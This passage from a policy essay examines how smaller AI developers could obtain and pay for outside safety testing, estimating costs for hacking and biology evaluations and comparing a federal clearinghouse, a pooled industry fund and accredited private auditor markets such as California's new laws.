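A developer that pays a testing firm does not have to persuade anyone that its model matters. It can also offer the firm generous access, such as a month with a version of the model that has no safeguards.

Finding a good firm is harder. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people know both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. Its members expect testers to show that they can protect sensitive information before receiving any. A small developer may not know how to check a tester's security, and could lose its most valuable asset if it chooses badly.

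Singapore has tried to help developers find testers. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, an independent process checks testing firms' technical ability, and accredited firms get introductions to organisations that want a test. The scheme covers applications built on generative AI, so it would suit a company selling a customer-service chatbot better than one that wants its model tested for biological weapons risks.

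*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a similar product, offered jointly by the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common check on how a company protects its customers' data, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. A firm that fine-tunes a model for banks might get more business from this product than from a government hacking test.

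Large developers are also competing for the same testers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would put evaluators inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which together would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times the American centre's budget. Smaller developers may eventually be able to hire some of the new testers if the money is spent on training them, but will have to wait longer and pay more if it is mostly spent on hiring people who already do this work.

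### Smaller developers that have had a test

Few smaller developers are known to have arranged an outside test before release. The clearest recent case is Z.ai, whose chosen security partners examined GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights. An older example is Anthropic, which arranged a test in 2023, when it was still a start-up.

Testers evaluated models from other smaller developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, without a request from those companies. This costs the developer nothing, but a company with a mediocre model might never be tested.

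Cisco, the networking company, built its own benchmark in July 2026 for its new open models for computer security, because it had no better way to measure what they could do. Amin Karbasi, its chief AI scientist, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", since a test on which every model scores 95% may only show that developers trained on it. Cisco can pay for testing, so its difficulty suggests that a suitable test may not exist. Axios did not report whether Cisco had approached an outside tester.

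No smaller developer has publicly described asking METR or a government institute for a test and being refused, though a refused company would have little reason to say so.

### Running public tests first

The cheapest route starts with tests that anyone can run. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, offers AILuminate, which covers 12 categories of hazard. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A developer can practise until satisfied, then submit the model. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the official test requires the model to be on a hosting service or available through an API (a connection that lets other programs use it), so the developer does not have to hand over the weights.

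The private prompts make it harder for a developer to train its model on the answers. But AILuminate tests how a chatbot responds to hazardous requests, so its results are little help in judging whether someone who stole the weights could use the model to attack a company network.

Running a set of benchmarks need not cost much. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports what the testing company Artificial Analysis paid to test models available in early 2025. It paid $81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $109 for GPT-4o and $345 for o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering. Testing twelve reasoning models cost about $5,200, an average of $433 each, while testing more than 80 other models cost about $2,400, an average of at most $30 each. Newer models can work for much longer on a single task, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of testing agents.

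An outsider can then check the developer's results. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who rerun some or all of a developer's tests, often focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. It thinks such limited checks may be enough for models far from those thresholds. The government institutes' guidance on automated tests is free. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes that guidance as help for third-party evaluators.

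A company that fine-tunes a model for lawyers mainly needs to know whether its training made the model more dangerous. It could run the same public tests on the original and the modified model, then pay an outsider to spend five days repeating the comparison. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the check would cost $10,000, plus perhaps a few hundred dollars for computing. If the scores barely changed, the company could reasonably rely on earlier tests of the original model for the abilities it had compared. It would need to test the safeguards separately.

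### What a cyber test and a biology test might cost

A company that trains its own model needs more than this. Suppose it hires private firms for one hacking test and one biology test, each lasting 20 business days and using a version of the model without safeguards. Most of this budget is based on assumptions because testing firms do not usually publish their fees.

| Item | Hacking test | Biology test | Basis |
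|---|---|---|---|
| Three testers for 20 days at $2,000 a day each | $120,000 | $120,000 | Assumption |
| Ten days to review the results and write the report | $20,000 | $20,000 | Assumption |
| Computing | $7,200 | $1,000 | Published price, assumed use |
| Developer's own staff, 20 days at $1,500 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Assumption |
| **Basic test** | **$177,200** | **$171,000** | |
| One unpublished software flaw | $50,000 to $100,000 | – | Canal's estimate, reported by Axios |
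| Trial with volunteers | – | $100,000 | Assumption |
| **Test with extras** | **$227,200 to $277,200** | **$271,000** | |

The computing prices come from CloudSigma's *Pricing*, which lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. In the hacking test, the model makes 30 attempts at a simulated attack with 100 million tokens each. If it reads 95% of those tokens and writes the rest, an attempt costs $240. This estimate is probably too high, because many providers give discounts for text the model has already read. In the biology test, the model writes 5,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each. The volunteer trial pays 40 people $500 a day for three days to attempt harmless laboratory-planning tasks, half of them with the model's help, and also requires 20 days of testers' time.

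The two basic tests cost about $348,000 together, and nearly all of that pays for people. If testers charged $4,000 a day instead of $2,000, the total would rise to about $628,000. Computing becomes a larger part of the cost if the developer wants stronger evidence about hacking. Making 300 attempts instead of 30, for example, would add $64,800.

With both extras, the total is at most about $548,000. That is 2.7% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 million, 0.27% for one earning $200 million and 0.0027% for one earning $20 billion. If the smallest company released four models a year and bought the full set of tests each time, it would spend 11% of its revenue on them. It would probably save the full set for major releases and rerun only the most important tests after minor updates.

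An unpublished flaw is useful for testing because the model cannot have learned the solution in training. Testers have to buy such flaws, and Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that they would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Each flaw makes only one test question. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 5% to 10% of the smallest company's revenue if it paid alone. A testing firm could spread the cost over ten clients, at $100,000 to $200,000 each, but the flaws might not stay secret long enough to test all ten. The software's maker might find and fix them, and a developer that hosts its own model might see them in the testers' requests.

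A cheaper option is to test a model on flaws whose fixes have just been released, as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox for about $1,000 per working attack. This tests whether a model can exploit a flaw after seeing the fix, which is easier than discovering the flaw. It may be the better test for a smaller developer that mainly wants to know whether criminals could use its model to attack computers that are slow to get updates.

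### Whether the results would be comparable

The hacking test in this budget could be comparable to a government institute's ordinary test. The testers would have four weeks, a model with its safeguards removed and as many tokens per attempt as AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview. The main doubt is whether the firm already has a good enough simulated network, since $120,000 would not pay for both a test and a new network like The Last Ones.

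The biology test would probably be less comparable. A firm can buy or write questions about laboratory work, but a model that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. A trial with 40 volunteers would help, though it could easily miss a modest effect. Governments also cannot tell a private firm which answers would worry them most.

Both tests work better on a weak model than on a strong one. If a model repeatedly fails at the first steps of an attack and makes basic errors about laboratory procedures, a competent private firm can say with some confidence that the model poses little danger in those areas, even without secret knowledge or a $100,000 flaw. If the model passes all the firm's tests, the firm can say only that it needs a harder one, and the government may be the only organisation that has one. Most smaller developers can therefore buy a reasonably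 convincing answer, but the few whose models are close to the best may not be able to.

### A federal clearinghouse

Several proposals would change who chooses and pays the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to developers. Developers could opt in to an industry fee that would fund the audits. The memo compares this with car crash tests, which consumers trust because the manufacturer does not run them.

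Assigning auditors through a central clearinghouse would help smaller developers because they would not need to know whom to ask, and auditors could not keep choosing the most famous clients. The clearinghouse could send work to new auditors before they were well known. The memo also calls for sustainable funding for new firms.

How much the clearinghouse helps smaller developers would depend largely on how it sets its fee. Suppose it pays for 100 tests a year at $500,000 each, or $50 million. Five large developers, each with $20 billion in revenue, get 11 tests each, and 45 smaller ones, each with $20 million in revenue, get one each. If all 50 paid the same fee, each would pay $1 million, and a smaller developer would do better to hire its own tester for half that. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a smaller developer would pay about $10,000 and a large one about $9.9 million.

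The proportional fee would make testing affordable for nearly everyone, but large developers might not join. Each could buy its 11 tests privately for $5.5 million, so joining would cost it an extra $4.4 million a year. If all five stayed out, the smaller developers would each have to pay the full $500,000, the same as without the clearinghouse. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory. It could also make membership worth the extra cost, for instance by limiting federal AI purchases to members.

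The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of the government that ran it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that federal agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves, in part because recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies more vulnerable to political influence. But an official who assigns the auditors could still act politically, by sending the toughest one to a company the president disliked or leaving a foreign developer at the back of the queue. Assigning qualified auditors at random would make this harder.

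### A pooled fund

Large developers could also pay into a common fund without waiting for Congress. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each top company at the time, roughly what a large American corporation pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the testers.

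Their main aim is to stop testers from depending on the companies they examine. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. A tester paid by the fund would have less to lose by criticising a developer. Testers would also have to stop testing a company after a set period.

The proposal does not promise tests to companies that do not contribute, but it could add them cheaply. If five companies each paid the minimum of $10 million and the fund set aside a tenth of the money, it could buy ten tests a year for smaller developers at $500,000 each. Contributors might object to helping their competitors, but a disaster involving a smaller company's model could bring new laws and public anger on the whole industry.

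A smaller developer might have its own doubts about a fund that its largest competitors paid for, such as who could see the results and whether the contributors had any say in which models the fund tested. Koivula and Tlaie suggest giving industry and civil society a voice in the fund, but they want the non-profit to administer it, partly because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust law.

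*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the large developers, would prefer pooled or government money to fund Accenture's evaluation work, but will pay for it directly because neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool, so even if a pooled fund paid for the testing, the two companies would still have plenty of other business to protect.

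### A market of private auditors

The option closest to current practice is a market in which developers choose and pay their own auditors under common rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialities, and a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also recommends that small auditors work together when none has all the necessary skills. A group of biologists could then examine one part of a model without learning how to audit a whole company.

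California has begun to build a market of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, but those that do may pay them reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

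Hiring an auditor may help a developer in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A large developer could easily afford such an audit. A smaller one with an equally careful safety programme but no audit might have to do more to show that it was careful, even though the law does not require an audit.

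The other law sets up a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will pay an annual fee, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Registered auditors who are licensed accountants will be exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions. The exemption makes sense if accountancy rules already impose similar duties, but it also means accounting firms will have less new paperwork than a start-up of AI researchers.

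National rules are looser. In September, some of the largest AI companies joined a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls. Desai complains that the accord does not define who may do this work or how independent they must be, so a thorough examination and a superficial one could both satisfy it. Desai also warns that smaller firms could not take part if the process became too expensive.

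### Who would gain from accreditation

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would probably benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by cheaper, careless competitors. A developer that wants a favourable report has an incentive to hire the cheapest and least thorough auditor. Rules could prevent that, but they could also stop a good new firm from competing on price.

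FedRAMP, the American scheme for approving cloud services used by the federal government, must reject evidence from any independent assessor it has not recognised, and an assessor that loses recognition twice can never get it back (FedRAMP, 2026). A similarly strict rule for AI would give buyers confidence in every recognised tester. But if only a handful of firms qualified at first, a smaller developer might have fewer testers to choose from than it has now.

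Meeting the requirements for accreditation can cost far more than the official fee, so the fee is unlikely to be what keeps new testers out. The IEEE, an engineers' association, charges new lead assessors $999 a year to license its AI ethics assessments. Suppose the security, insurance and paperwork needed for accreditation in AI testing cost $200,000 a year. A firm that did 100 tests a year would need to add $2,000 to the price of each one, while a firm that did four would need to add $50,000. Small testing firms would find it hard to compete, and the smaller developers that might have hired them would lose a cheaper option.

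Experience requirements could have the same effect. Koivula and Tlaie want testers to have a demonstrated record of attacking models to find their weaknesses. This is sensible, but large developers decide who gets to build that record on the most capable closed models. It would be fairer to give newcomers a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it. Open-weight models would work well for this, since anyone can modify them without permission.

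Accrediting testers would probably help smaller developers most if a clearinghouse assigned the tests, because a new accredited firm would then get work without having to win clients. In an ordinary market, large developers could book accredited firms months ahead, which might leave none free to test a smaller company's model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing accreditation with public testing tools and with brokers who introduce evaluators to AI companies. A broker could also count the developers that asked for a test and didn't get one, a number nobody publishes today.
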